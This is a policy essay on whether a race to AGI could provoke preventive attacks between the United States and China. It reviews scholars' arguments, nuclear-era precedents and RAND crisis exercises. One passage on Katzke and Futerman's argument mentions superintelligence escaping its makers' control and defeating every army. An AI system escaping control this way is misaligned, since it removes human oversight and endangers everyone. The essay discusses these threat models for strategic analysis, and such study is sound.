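Fearon is closer to them on subnuclear dominance than on a monopoly. He accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, and that a one-sided ability to shut down an enemy's command networks could greatly strengthen a conventional attack, at least for a while. A government that cares about Taiwan could therefore agree with everything he says about nuclear weapons and still fear losing the race.

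Fearon thinks that if both sides had such cyberweapons, war might become slightly less likely. Neither side could be sure that its own systems would work, so starting a war would be riskier. This holds only if leaders know that the enemy may have got into their systems.

Rendall and colleagues, replying to Fearon on the possibility of a monopoly, argue that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Before modern medicine, people could hardly have imagined viruses, yet biological warfare is now a real danger. People who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives no reason to think a monopoly is likely and does not help a government decide what to defend against.

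Fearon's best point still seems to hold. A leader needs to be confident beforehand that an attack will succeed, as well as have the necessary weapons. Even a superintelligence that could disarm China would have to persuade an American president who had no way to check its plan. The attack might still go ahead if the president trusted the machine completely or had lost control of it.

### What leaders believe about AGI

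Peace may depend less on whether AGI could win a nuclear war than on whether leaders think it could, which is the central point of Mueller's essay. A government could attack a project that had no chance of producing a decisive weapon, or ignore one that did. Even if Fearon is right, that makes Americans safer only if China's leaders agree with him. Fearon expects few leaders to plan a nuclear strike because of AGI, but he thinks that in an intense crisis each side might fear that the other was about to strike first.

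Mueller points out that AGI would lead to war only if it gave some leader a motive to attack and that leader then decided that attacking was better than the alternatives. Public discussion concentrates on the motive, but many hostile leaders in the past have decided not to fight. Mueller sees no obvious reason for deterrence to work less well over AI than over other issues, unless AI convinces leaders that the world has become much more dangerous. His main example of the risk is Japan in 1941, whose leaders were desperate enough to begin a disastrous war. Chinese leaders who expected to lose the race to AGI decisively might feel the same. Sabotage and other small attacks also worry him, because they seem to take little effort and be easy to deny, yet could still escalate.

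If beliefs are so important, careless claims about AGI can be dangerous. Mueller advises a country that leads the race not to exaggerate what AGI could do in war. He concedes that the US government has only limited influence over such claims, because companies make large claims to attract investment. Katzke and Futerman cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who in 2024 called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. They argue that such statements give China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security.

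Rivals may also agree about how little they know but draw opposite conclusions. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Eric Drexler observes that what one government considers sensible hedging may look like aggression to another, and that ambiguity that one culture accepts may seem deceitful to another. Soldiers, spies, scientists and politicians within one government may differ in the same way. States can also be wrong about what their rivals know. In 2023 the United States discovered Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had been inside important American infrastructure for years.

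Suppose the United States builds up defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks because it does not know what China can do. American officials see this as a precaution. Chinese officials, who are just as unsure, may see a country preparing to attack without fear of retaliation. Both sides already know that the future of AI is uncertain, so telling them this would not remove the misunderstanding.

However, Drexler also thinks that uncertainty can keep the peace. As long as no state can be confident of winning an AI arms race, cooperation looks safer than a bid for dominance. The danger comes when that uncertainty ends, because a state that believes, rightly or wrongly, that it is losing might take extreme measures. He mentions a nuclear explosion high above the sea, whose electromagnetic pulse could destroy data centres hundreds of kilometres away without directly killing anyone. The attacker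 might gamble that its enemy would respond in the same way and go no further.

This is a problem for Kreps, who hopes that clarity will calm rivals. Clarity about how wars escalate probably would calm them, but the test results and computing figures she recommends publishing would also show a state that it was falling behind. She does not explain why that state would stay calm. Her hope is more plausible if rivals are roughly equal or have already agreed on what the winner may do.

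Rendall and colleagues doubt that a preventive attack is likely, partly because leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might also fail to stop an AI project, and it is hard to imagine a state bombing a nuclear power's data centres over activity that looks harmless. But they do not rule an attack out. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and an intelligence explosion that outsiders could see might provoke the same resolve. An AI race would also make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

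Disbelief offers protection only until the evidence becomes convincing. That evidence might be an intelligence explosion already in progress, which would leave a frightened government very little time to act. Because it had dismissed the idea, the government would also have made no plans and held no talks with its rival.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they report that most talk of a race comes from Americans, many of them in the technology industry. But this talk could persuade China's leaders that they need to start racing, so American officials who overestimate China's effort could help cause the race they fear.

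### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating if its supporters' own assumptions are true. Those assumptions are that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed, and care about survival above all. They are responding to a supporter of racing who might accept all the dangers described above but still think the United States must not come second.

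Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it brought a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could keep up with gradual gains, and only if it overcame nuclear deterrence. A well-informed rival would therefore see an American project as a threat to its existence and have reason to attack the data centres or chip factories before the project was complete. The rival might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles and hope that the war stayed limited.

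Katzke and Futerman find only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of such an attack, and none of them works well. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to. The United States might hide the project, but the enormous data centres and their power use would reveal it. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but that would require a very close race, with no time to spare for safety. Security strong enough to stop China from stealing the results and erasing the American lead would give China more reason to attack.

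The same assumptions imply a greater danger of losing control. A system that could defeat every army would threaten its makers if it escaped their control, and a sudden leap in its abilities would leave little time to develop new safeguards. Even if the safeguards held, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country, so an American race to protect democracy from China might end democracy in the United States.

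Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the coordination game in Abraham and colleagues' model. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. Inspections could be quite unreliable and still provide that much confidence. The threshold depends heavily on the value of mutual restraint. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, a state would need to see more than a one in two chance.

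Another of their examples shows how trust can fail. The United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it does not build, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will, an outcome it considers just as bad as losing control. So it builds, although it would prefer that nobody did. It would hold back if it thought China was less than 10 percent likely to build.

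The argument is a good reply to anyone who accepts both assumptions, but many people don't. Fearon rejects the assumption of a decisive advantage, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders are well informed. A government might race because it expects AI to bring wealth and a modest military edge. Katzke and Futerman recognise that the benefits of AGI may come from spreading it through the economy, in which case a rival would have less reason to attack.

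Leaders may also hold inconsistent beliefs, thinking that superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth a race without thinking that a rival would fight to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues find this inconsistency in Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to win a healthy lead and then use part of it to work on safety. He seemed to assume that China would not attack during the race, and that the United States could afterwards either intimidate it into accepting safety rules or overthrow its government with acceptable losses. A government could still act on such beliefs after critics pointed out the inconsistency.

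### If the dates are wrong

These authors expect AGI or superintelligence at very different times, and several give no date.

| Author | Assumed date | Unknown feared | Route to conflict | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreps | AGI in 15 to 30 years | Rivals' abilities and intentions before AGI | Misreading a rival in a crisis | Faster and more visible progress |
| Brundage | Most computer work by the end of 2027 | Whether safeguards can keep up | Flash war, or a strike before a rival pulls ahead | Common standards, with checks and incentives |
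| Fearon | None needed | Who will gain access to weapons of mass destruction | Terrorism, or fear of a first strike in a crisis | Secure nuclear forces and limits on dangerous uses |
| Mueller | AGI in the 2030s or later | What leaders believe AGI can do | Preventive attack, perhaps a covert one | Deterrence, modest claims and talks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | None given | Whether a breakthrough will give one state a monopoly of power | Attack before the breakthrough | Mutual threats of sabotage (MAIM) |
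| Katzke and Futerman | Possibly the coming years | Whether the rival will hold back | Attack on a superintelligence project | A verified agreement not to build it |
| Drexler | None given | How a rival interprets the same uncertainty | Extreme measures by a state that thinks it is losing | Cooperation in small steps |
| Rendall and colleagues | AGI within decades, perhaps sooner | Whether people can control superintelligence | A visible intelligence explosion, or Taiwan | Safety research, shared where possible |

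Kreps's case for speed depends most on when AGI arrives. If it arrives by 2028, little of the ambiguous period is left to shorten, and rival governments will not have time to build forecasting systems and agree on how to test them. If it takes another 60 years, moving somewhat faster still leaves decades of ambiguity. Her case for making progress visible does not depend on the arrival date.

Brundage's argument would be less urgent if AGI were 25 years away, because governments would have time to agree on standards, but much of it would still hold. A flash war requires automated weapons rather than AGI, and companies are already cutting corners. His fear of an early strike depends more on the pace of change than on the date. A sudden leap after twenty slow years would be as dangerous as one in 2027, and perhaps more so if the slow years had made governments complacent. The monopoly of power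 that Hendrycks and colleagues describe also depends on a large lead rather than on the date.

Fearon writes that his arguments do not depend critically on when AGI arrives. This is less true of the countermeasures than of the limits he describes, such as the unpredictability of a coin toss, which do not change with time. Governments need time to isolate command networks, build decoys and find new hiding places for submarines. If AGI weakened a country's deterrent within months, that country might be vulnerable until it caught up. Fearon admits that such delays could matter for conventional forces and that an earlier AGI would be more destabilising. His conclusion is therefore most likely to hold if AGI comes late or its military effects spread slowly.

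Mueller expects AGI in the 2030s or later, and he expects armies and economies to take more than a few years after that to adopt it. On that timeline, leaders would have time to correct their mistakes, though they would have less if AGI came sooner. But his central claim would hold even if AGI never came, because a government could still attack a rival's project in the mistaken belief that it was about to succeed.

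The kind of agreement Katzke and Futerman propose could fail if superintelligence came too early or too late. States would have no time to negotiate if it were a year away, and inspectors might no longer know where to look if it were decades away. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, but they note that this could change. Rendall and colleagues think better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware.

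A late date would create a different problem for Drexler's argument, which relies on rivals remaining unsure who would win. A race that lasted decades would give them more chances to find out.

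## Historical cases of preventive attack and their bearing on AGI

Experts who argue about AGI are partly guessing how frightened leaders would behave. No leader has faced a rival with AGI, but several have faced a rival's nuclear programme without knowing how advanced it was. Some raced to build a weapon first, some attacked the rival's programme, and some let it succeed. Historians now know, at least roughly, how advanced most of those programmes were.

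### Germany, 1939–45

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The following summer Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that fission could lead to extremely powerful bombs, and physicists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would build such a bomb first. American and British officials knew little about German progress and assumed that Germany had a head start. The United States launched the Manhattan Project in 1942.

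By then the German army was losing interest in an atomic bomb. It concluded during 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the programme shrank to a modest research effort. The programme's physicists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction.

Besides racing to build a bomb first, the Allies tried to sabotage the German program. Their main target was a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water, which the German reactor design needed. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* recounts that a British commando raid failed in 1942. Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant in November 1943, delaying production by a few months, and in 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany. Most of these attacks came after Germany had given up on a wartime bomb. But the two sides were already at war, so an attack could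 hardly make relations worse, and even a small chance of a German bomb could justify it.

In November 1944 an American intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg that showed how little progress Germany had made towards an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project once he learned that there was no German bomb to fear, but nearly everyone else stayed. Fear of a German bomb had started the project, but by then the government had other uses for the weapon, and the United States dropped two on Japan three months after Germany surrendered. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. If they are right, proof that China is not racing might also do little to slow the American companies, which are competing with each other as well.

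### The Soviet Union after 1945

For four years the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. In 1948 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably test a bomb in mid-1953. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, had expected it to take much longer. The Soviet test came in August 1949, partly because Soviet spies had worked inside the Manhattan Project.

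Some Americans wanted a war before the Soviet Union caught up, and became more vocal after the Soviet atomic test. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, publicly proposed starting a war to force the Soviets to cooperate for peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech. Officials had already considered the idea in a secret strategy review that spring. They thought atomic bombing alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender, that its army could still take most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. President Eisenhower wondered privately in 1953 whether he had a duty to fight before the Soviets grew stronger, but his government ruled out preventive war soon afterwards.

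American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to get the atomic bomb about four years later than it did, and this mistake may have helped to keep the peace. Leaders who expected their monopoly to last until 1953 had little reason to fight for it in 1949. Accurate intelligence would not necessarily have caused a war, because there were other reasons for restraint. For example, the United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in 1948.

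### China, 1963–64

President Kennedy was deeply worried that China would soon get the bomb. According to Fuhrmann, his options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. In July 1963 his envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting together against the programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

Opinion in the Johnson administration turned against an attack. A 1964 State Department study concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not greatly change the balance of power, and that a raid would probably delay China's nuclear program by only a few years. In September, Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather see China test a bomb than attack its nuclear sites unprovoked. China tested one on 16 October.

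American intelligence had expected China's first nuclear test to come after the end of 1964. It had also expected a plutonium bomb, but the Chinese used enriched uranium. A raid planned on these estimates might have focused on the wrong plant.

Johnson's advisers never settled when China's bomb would come or how it worked, but they decided that they could live with it. In terms of the earlier illustration, they lowered the harm they expected from the rival's success, which raises the probability at which an attack becomes worthwhile. Their judgement turned out well, since an American president visited Beijing less than eight years later, but nobody could have known this in 1964.

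### Iraq, 1981 and 2003

Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed that Iraq's Osirak reactor would give Saddam Hussein several bombs, which Saddam would use against Israel. France had supplied the reactor, officially for civilian use, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had it under safeguards. Iranian jets had slightly damaged it in 1980, early in the Iran-Iraq War. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

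Begin had to decide before Iraq's reactor was running, because bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Israel therefore had to act on incomplete evidence or lose the chance. It also needed to destroy only one building.

Scholars still dispute how useful Osirak would have been for making bombs, and how much the raid achieved. Iraq afterwards started a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium, which was harder to monitor and attack. Outsiders learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Fuhrmann reports that American bombers missed some nuclear sites in that war because the United States did not know where they were, or even that they existed.

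American analysts had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 and were reluctant to do so again. In October 2002 they reported that Iraq had restarted the programme and would probably have a weapon by the end of the decade unless someone stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. That autumn President George W. Bush argued that the United States could not wait for final proof, since the proof might be a nuclear explosion. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA said that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived programme. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March.

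American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq's nuclear programme had ended in 1991. Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to think he might still have forbidden weapons, which made his denials to the United States less convincing. The Iraq war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 people.

Four years later Bush faced a similar choice and decided not to attack. Israel had found a reactor under construction at al Kibar in Syria, and its prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked him to bomb it. American agencies were confident that it was a reactor but had little confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. Bush wrote in his memoir, which Fuhrmann quotes, that the bombing itself would be easy but that attacking a sovereign country without warning would bring "severe blowback". Israel, with much the same evidence, bombed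 the site in September 2007. Syria was Israel's neighbour and had fought it several times, so a mistaken decision to wait could have been far worse for Israel than for the United States.

### Iran, June 2025

Outsiders knew much more about Iran's nuclear material than about its intentions. In May 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That is close to weapons grade, and would be enough for about nine bombs if enriched further. American intelligence agencies had reported in March that Iran was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Israel's government said that Iran had recently taken steps towards a bomb and could finish one quickly.

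Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and nine days later the United States bombed the enrichment sites at Fordow and Natanz and a complex at Isfahan. Israeli leaders described the danger as urgent, but they also had an unusual opportunity, because fighting in 2024 had weakened Iran's air defences and its ally Hezbollah. President Trump publicly rejected his intelligence director's assessment.

Unlike in the other cases, nobody can yet check whether the belief behind the attack was correct, because it concerned what Iran's leaders would have decided. Early American estimates of how long the attack had delayed Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months to about two years. After the attack, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer confirm where the enriched uranium was. The attack therefore left outsiders less sure of Iran's capabilities than before. By March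 2026 Iran and the United States were in conflict again.

The Iranian case is evidence against the hope that monitoring will prevent attacks on AI projects. Inspectors had measured Iran's uranium closely, and their measurements became part of the argument for bombing it. Americans could similarly use a register of every AI chip in China to assess China's capabilities, but not its intentions.

### What the wider record shows

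Fuhrmann, writing before the attack on Iran, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which a state targeted the nuclear facilities or materials of a country without nuclear weapons. All but a handful took place during wars already under way. He also lists plans that were never carried out. India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but India called it off at the last minute. The Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African nuclear plant in the 1970s but did not get it.

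The main statistical study is *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010). Kreps also wrote the essay on the "pre-AGI zone". They collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. They found three features that made this more likely: a history of violent conflict between the two countries, a highly autocratic government in the country with the programme, and divergent foreign policy interests.

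Fuhrmann and Kreps estimated a coefficient of 2.845 for violent conflict, with a standard error of 1.006. The coefficient is on the scale of their statistical model, so it does not mean that conflict makes an attack 2.8 times as likely. The implied 95 percent confidence interval, about 0.87 to 4.82, supports a link between past fighting and attacks but leaves its strength very uncertain, as one would expect with so few events. Fox and colleagues reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same result, which rules out a calculation error but not a mistake in deciding which plans counted as serious.

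Fuhrmann and Kreps also report that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter states from attacking. This seems to conflict with Fuhrmann's own historical account, in which the United States refrained from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences, and India worried about condemnation when it decided not to attack Kahuta. Part of the explanation may be that the study covers serious consideration of an attack as well as attacks themselves, so it would include a government that drew up plans and then abandoned them for fear of the consequences.

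The finding also comes from cases in which the target had no nuclear weapons. Iraq, for example, could not have destroyed Tel Aviv in reply to the Osirak raid. Such cases do not show that China or the United States would ignore the other's nuclear arsenal.

All three of the study's risk factors would be present if the United States faced a Chinese AGI project. The two countries fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953, China is highly autocratic, and their interests diverge. But the same was true in 1963, ten years after the Korean War, and the United States did not attack. The factors seem to predict whether leaders will discuss an attack better than whether they will order one.

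The historical cases are even less useful as a guide to a Chinese attack on an American project. According to Fuhrmann, every strike on a country without nuclear weapons hit an undemocratic one, perhaps because other governments expect legislatures and courts to restrain democratic leaders. China's leaders may not find American institutions reassuring. In 1967, Egypt had plans to destroy Dimona, Israel's main nuclear facility, even though Israel was a democracy.

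### RAND's application to AGI

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to AGI. They set aside whether AGI is technically possible and ask what the political consequences would be if progress continued.

Their framework has four variables, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes from the final report in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). The first is the kind of power shift a state expects, including its size and speed. Johnson's advisers expected a small one from China, and Begin expected a catastrophic one from Iraq. The second is how well the available forms of prevention would work. The prospects were much better against a single reactor in 1981 than against the Soviet Union in 1950.

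The third factor is how much harm a preventive attack would bring on the attacker. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor did not start a wider war, whereas American planners expected to lose Europe if they attacked the Soviet Union. The last factor is whether leaders expect the rival to start a war or make extreme demands once it is stronger. This expectation explains a good deal that power alone cannot. The United States would never have bombed British laboratories in the early 1950s to delay a British bomb, and Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants despite suspicions about them, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. An American government would probably react just as calmly to a British AGI.

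Burdette and Demelash find that the pressure to attack is greatest when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect these changes to come quickly and the first mover to keep its lead. Clark infers that much depends on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", or convinced that AGI will transform the world. This creates a dilemma for people who want governments to take AI seriously. Convincing a president that superintelligence is dangerous may help produce safety rules, but it may also give that president a reason to bomb a rival's data centres. Clark expects most people to say immediately that leaders should be informed, but he does not think this settles the matter.

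Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios in which such pressure might lead to war and conclude that the probability is low in absolute terms. They consider war more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. Their revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, discusses preventive attacks, which need not become wars.

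Most of the debate concerns a laggard that attacks the leader. Katzke and Futerman, for example, warn that an American project would give China reason to strike. But there are sensible reasons to fear the leader more. A laggard has to act before anyone knows whether the leader's project will succeed. A state that already has AGI knows roughly what AGI can do and what would be lost if others had it too, and it might be able to use AGI to attack with fewer losses. It would therefore be less uncertain about what it would gain and lose by attacking.

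The United States let the only nuclear monopoly in history end without a war, which is evidence against expecting preventive attack. But this is only one case, and the United States had a reason for restraint that was specific to it: fifty bombs in 1948 could not stop the Soviet army from marching west. A government that believed its AGI could disable a rival's laboratories overnight without bloodshed would not have that reason. It might still, like the United States at the time, overestimate how long its monopoly would last and so see no hurry to defend it.

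Mueller's July 2025 paper for RAND, listed in Spanish as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, classifies how a state might respond to a rival about to win the race to AGI, focusing mostly on preventive action. He argues that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to act preventively especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while they cannot tell how large or how near the danger is. He expects the years before and after AGI's arrival to be tense, whereas Kreps expects AGI to calm matters once it exists.

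Bush's decisions about Iraq and Syria show both of Mueller's effects. In 2003, doubt about whether Iraq had a weapons programme was part of the case for war, because waiting for proof seemed too dangerous. In 2007, Bush declined to bomb a Syrian reactor, which Israel then destroyed, and a reason he declined was doubt about whether Syria had a weapons programme. The quality of the evidence does not explain the difference, because he had much better evidence of a reactor in Syria than of a nuclear programme in Iraq. The attacks of September 2001 probably explain some of it, as does his having been wrong about Iraq.

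*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), by Burdette, Mueller and other RAND researchers, covers other routes to war besides preventive attack and, as its title indicates, also concludes that a major war is unlikely. Because the papers' authorship overlaps, it adds little independent support to Burdette and Demelash's finding.

Others hold that a rival would certainly act against a superintelligence project. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, separates two of the claims behind this view. The first is that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had ASI, and the second is that China would therefore sabotage the American project. The nuclear record bears mostly on the second. Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb and Indira Gandhi feared a Pakistani one. Both considered a raid, but neither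 carried one out. Fear of grave danger has not reliably led to attack, though no state in these cases expected to lose as much as China would under the first claim.

### How far AGI resembles a nuclear programme

Nuclear programmes have been easier to observe than AGI development would be. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, observe that nuclear technology has visible infrastructure within a narrow field. Intelligence agencies still misjudged the nuclear programmes of Germany, the Soviet Union, China and Iraq, overestimating some and underestimating others. Because satellites cannot detect software, estimates of a rival's progress towards AGI are likely to be worse.

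The data centres might be easy to find but hard to destroy in sufficient numbers. Iraq and Syria each had one main facility when Israel attacked, Fuhrmann notes, but he lists six sites in Iran that an attacker would probably have to destroy. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, says there are hundreds of AI-related targets in the United States or China, and argues that neither country could hit so many in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A smaller attack might be enough if the most advanced training took place at only a few sites. Burdette and Demelash therefore recommend spreading AI work over dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity, according to Clark. This would make an attack less attractive once construction was finished, but a rival that saw construction begin might strike before then, as Israel struck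 Osirak before it began operating.

Civilian use did not protect Osirak, or the Iranian power station at Bushehr, which Iraq bombed several times in the 1980s, but neither contributed much to the economy when it was attacked. Vaynman and Volpe note that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, and the data centres that run them may also serve banks, hospitals and foreign companies. Attacking a data centre would therefore do far more harm to bystanders, including the attacker's own firms. That harm is a reason not to attack, but it evidently won't deter every government, since Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026. Civilian use also makes it harder for an attacker to know what a data centre is for, whereas even a government that was completely wrong about Iraq's weapons could agree with others about the purpose of a centrifuge.

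AI differs most from nuclear programmes in how easily a trained model can be copied. A country that loses a reactor needs years to build another, though its scientists keep their knowledge, as Iraq's did. A trained AI model is a large file, and its owner can store copies in many places within hours. Bombing the data centre that trained it would slow the training of a successor and limit how many copies could run at once, but the model would survive. An attack would therefore be most effective before training ended, when the attacker had the least evidence of what the model would be able to do. A country that was behind could also steal a finished model instead of bombing, an option that hardly existed with enriched uranium.

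Speed may matter more than any of these differences. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima, and China's programme took nearly ten years. American officials had well over a year to discuss a raid on China, consult the Soviet Union, commission studies and change their minds. An intelligence explosion might give leaders a few weeks. With so little time, they might attack on thin evidence, or fail to agree on anything before the rival finished. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a state that is behind can expect to catch up, and Clark reports that this would lower the risk of attack.

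The two most likely competitors both have nuclear weapons. The record contains no successful preventive strike on the homeland of a nuclear power, though Fuhrmann shows that nuclear weapons do not rule out an attack. The Soviet Union seriously considered bombing Chinese nuclear facilities during their border clashes in 1969, five years after China's first test, but did not do so. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1991, but they landed nowhere near it, and Iraq was already under heavy bombing by the United States and its allies.

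States may consider sabotage safer than open attack. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a computer program that wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel. Iran replaced the machines within months and did not go to war over them. A similar attack on an AI company might look equally tempting, and Mueller warns that threats of punishment deter poorly when the victim cannot prove who was responsible. However, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so Stuxnet does not show how China or the United States would respond to the destruction of its leading AI project.

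### What a few cases can support

States used force in four of the six main cases here (Germany, Osirak, Iraq in 2003 and Iran), and in Syria as well. This does not show that uncertainty about a rival's weapons usually leads to an attack, since these cases are famous largely because somebody attacked or nearly did. Australia and Sweden also looked into building nuclear weapons, and hardly anyone studies why no other country bombed them. Even Fuhrmann and Kreps's much larger collection depends on surviving records, so it would miss plans that a government considered and then hid.

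The cases are not independent either. The attackers were mostly the United States and Israel, Iraq was repeatedly the target, and the surprises of 1991 helped produce the errors of 2002. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?*, a chapter on nuclear history, describes historical work as a dialogue in which evidence shapes theories and theories shape how historians read the evidence. Readers can easily find support for the view they already hold, whether for preventive war in 1981 or for restraint in 1964.

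Historical evidence is scarcest for the case most relevant to an AGI race, a preventive attack by one great power on another that already has nuclear weapons. Great powers have seriously debated such an attack only twice, when the United States considered attacking the Soviet Union and when the Soviet Union considered attacking China. Neither attacked, but two peaceful outcomes cannot show that the danger was small. Even if the chance of attack had been 50 percent each time, there would have been a 25 percent chance that neither attack happened.

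The historical record is better at refuting general claims than at supporting them. States can attack without proof, as the 2003 invasion of Iraq showed, and they do not always fight to stop a dangerous rival from gaining a weapon that could destroy them, as the United States showed twice. Among the peacetime cases, expected losses distinguish the attacks from the cases of restraint better than the amount of uncertainty does. Israel knew less about Osirak in 1981 than inspectors knew about Iran's uranium in 2025, and it attacked both. The United States was unsure about China in 1964 and about Iraq in 2003, and it attacked only the country that it expected to defeat quickly. The losses that nuclear powers would expect therefore make an open attack between them over AGI less likely than the level of alarm alone would suggest, unless a leader comes to believe that AI has made those losses small.

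## Crisis exercises in which AGI seems to arrive

History offers only analogies to a race for AGI, so researchers also run policy exercises, in which people play officials and recommend responses to an invented crisis. RAND runs a series called "Day After AGI", in which players advise an American president. In an older game, Intelligence Rising, teams run rival governments and companies.

### How an exercise works

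Exercises differ in how much the players' decisions affect what happens next. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes three main types. In a decision game, which takes an hour or two, the organisers describe a situation and ask the players what they would do and why. Their answers usually don't affect what happens next. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator often judges what the players' actions achieve. A full-scale wargame can last days and take a year to plan.

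RAND's sessions, which it calls tabletop exercises, are closer to decision games. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation. They usually play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on the crisis, and they discuss options that their imaginary staffs have drawn up. Then the scenario jumps forward, usually to a worse situation, and they advise again. The exercise is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

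The format predates concern about AGI. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes six sessions, held in the first half of 1995, about information warfare during a conflict with Iran. RAND had already used the format to study nuclear proliferation.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that crisis exercises suit AGI because its effects could be so large, and are so hard to foresee, that the US government probably can't deal with most of them in advance and will develop its policy through crises instead. Rich Girven of RAND describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". A session can show which facts players ask for, which powers they wish they had, and which unknowns their advice depends on, but not how likely a crisis is.

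In October 2025 Girven counted 52 sessions and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations. The scenarios include Cyber Surprise, Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift. RAND's reports on the last three cover 20 sessions in total.

### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of a crisis exercise. Players first receive intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support because its system has passed a performance threshold that the company considers AGI.

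Players had to decide how much of this to believe. China's deadline was only a plan, and the company had an obvious interest in having its claim believed. The players also debated what was holding American companies back. They often recommended investment and looser energy regulation, and they suggested giving AI laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data.

The players disagreed about China. Some worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity, and they recommended obstructing China's progress or speeding up America's. Players who were more concerned about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

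Advice also depended on how much time players thought was left, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Two players who both accepted the company's claim could therefore give the president very different advice. A player who thought of AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person might conclude that the government had years to adapt. A player who thought of it as AI that can quickly make itself superhuman might conclude that the government had weeks.

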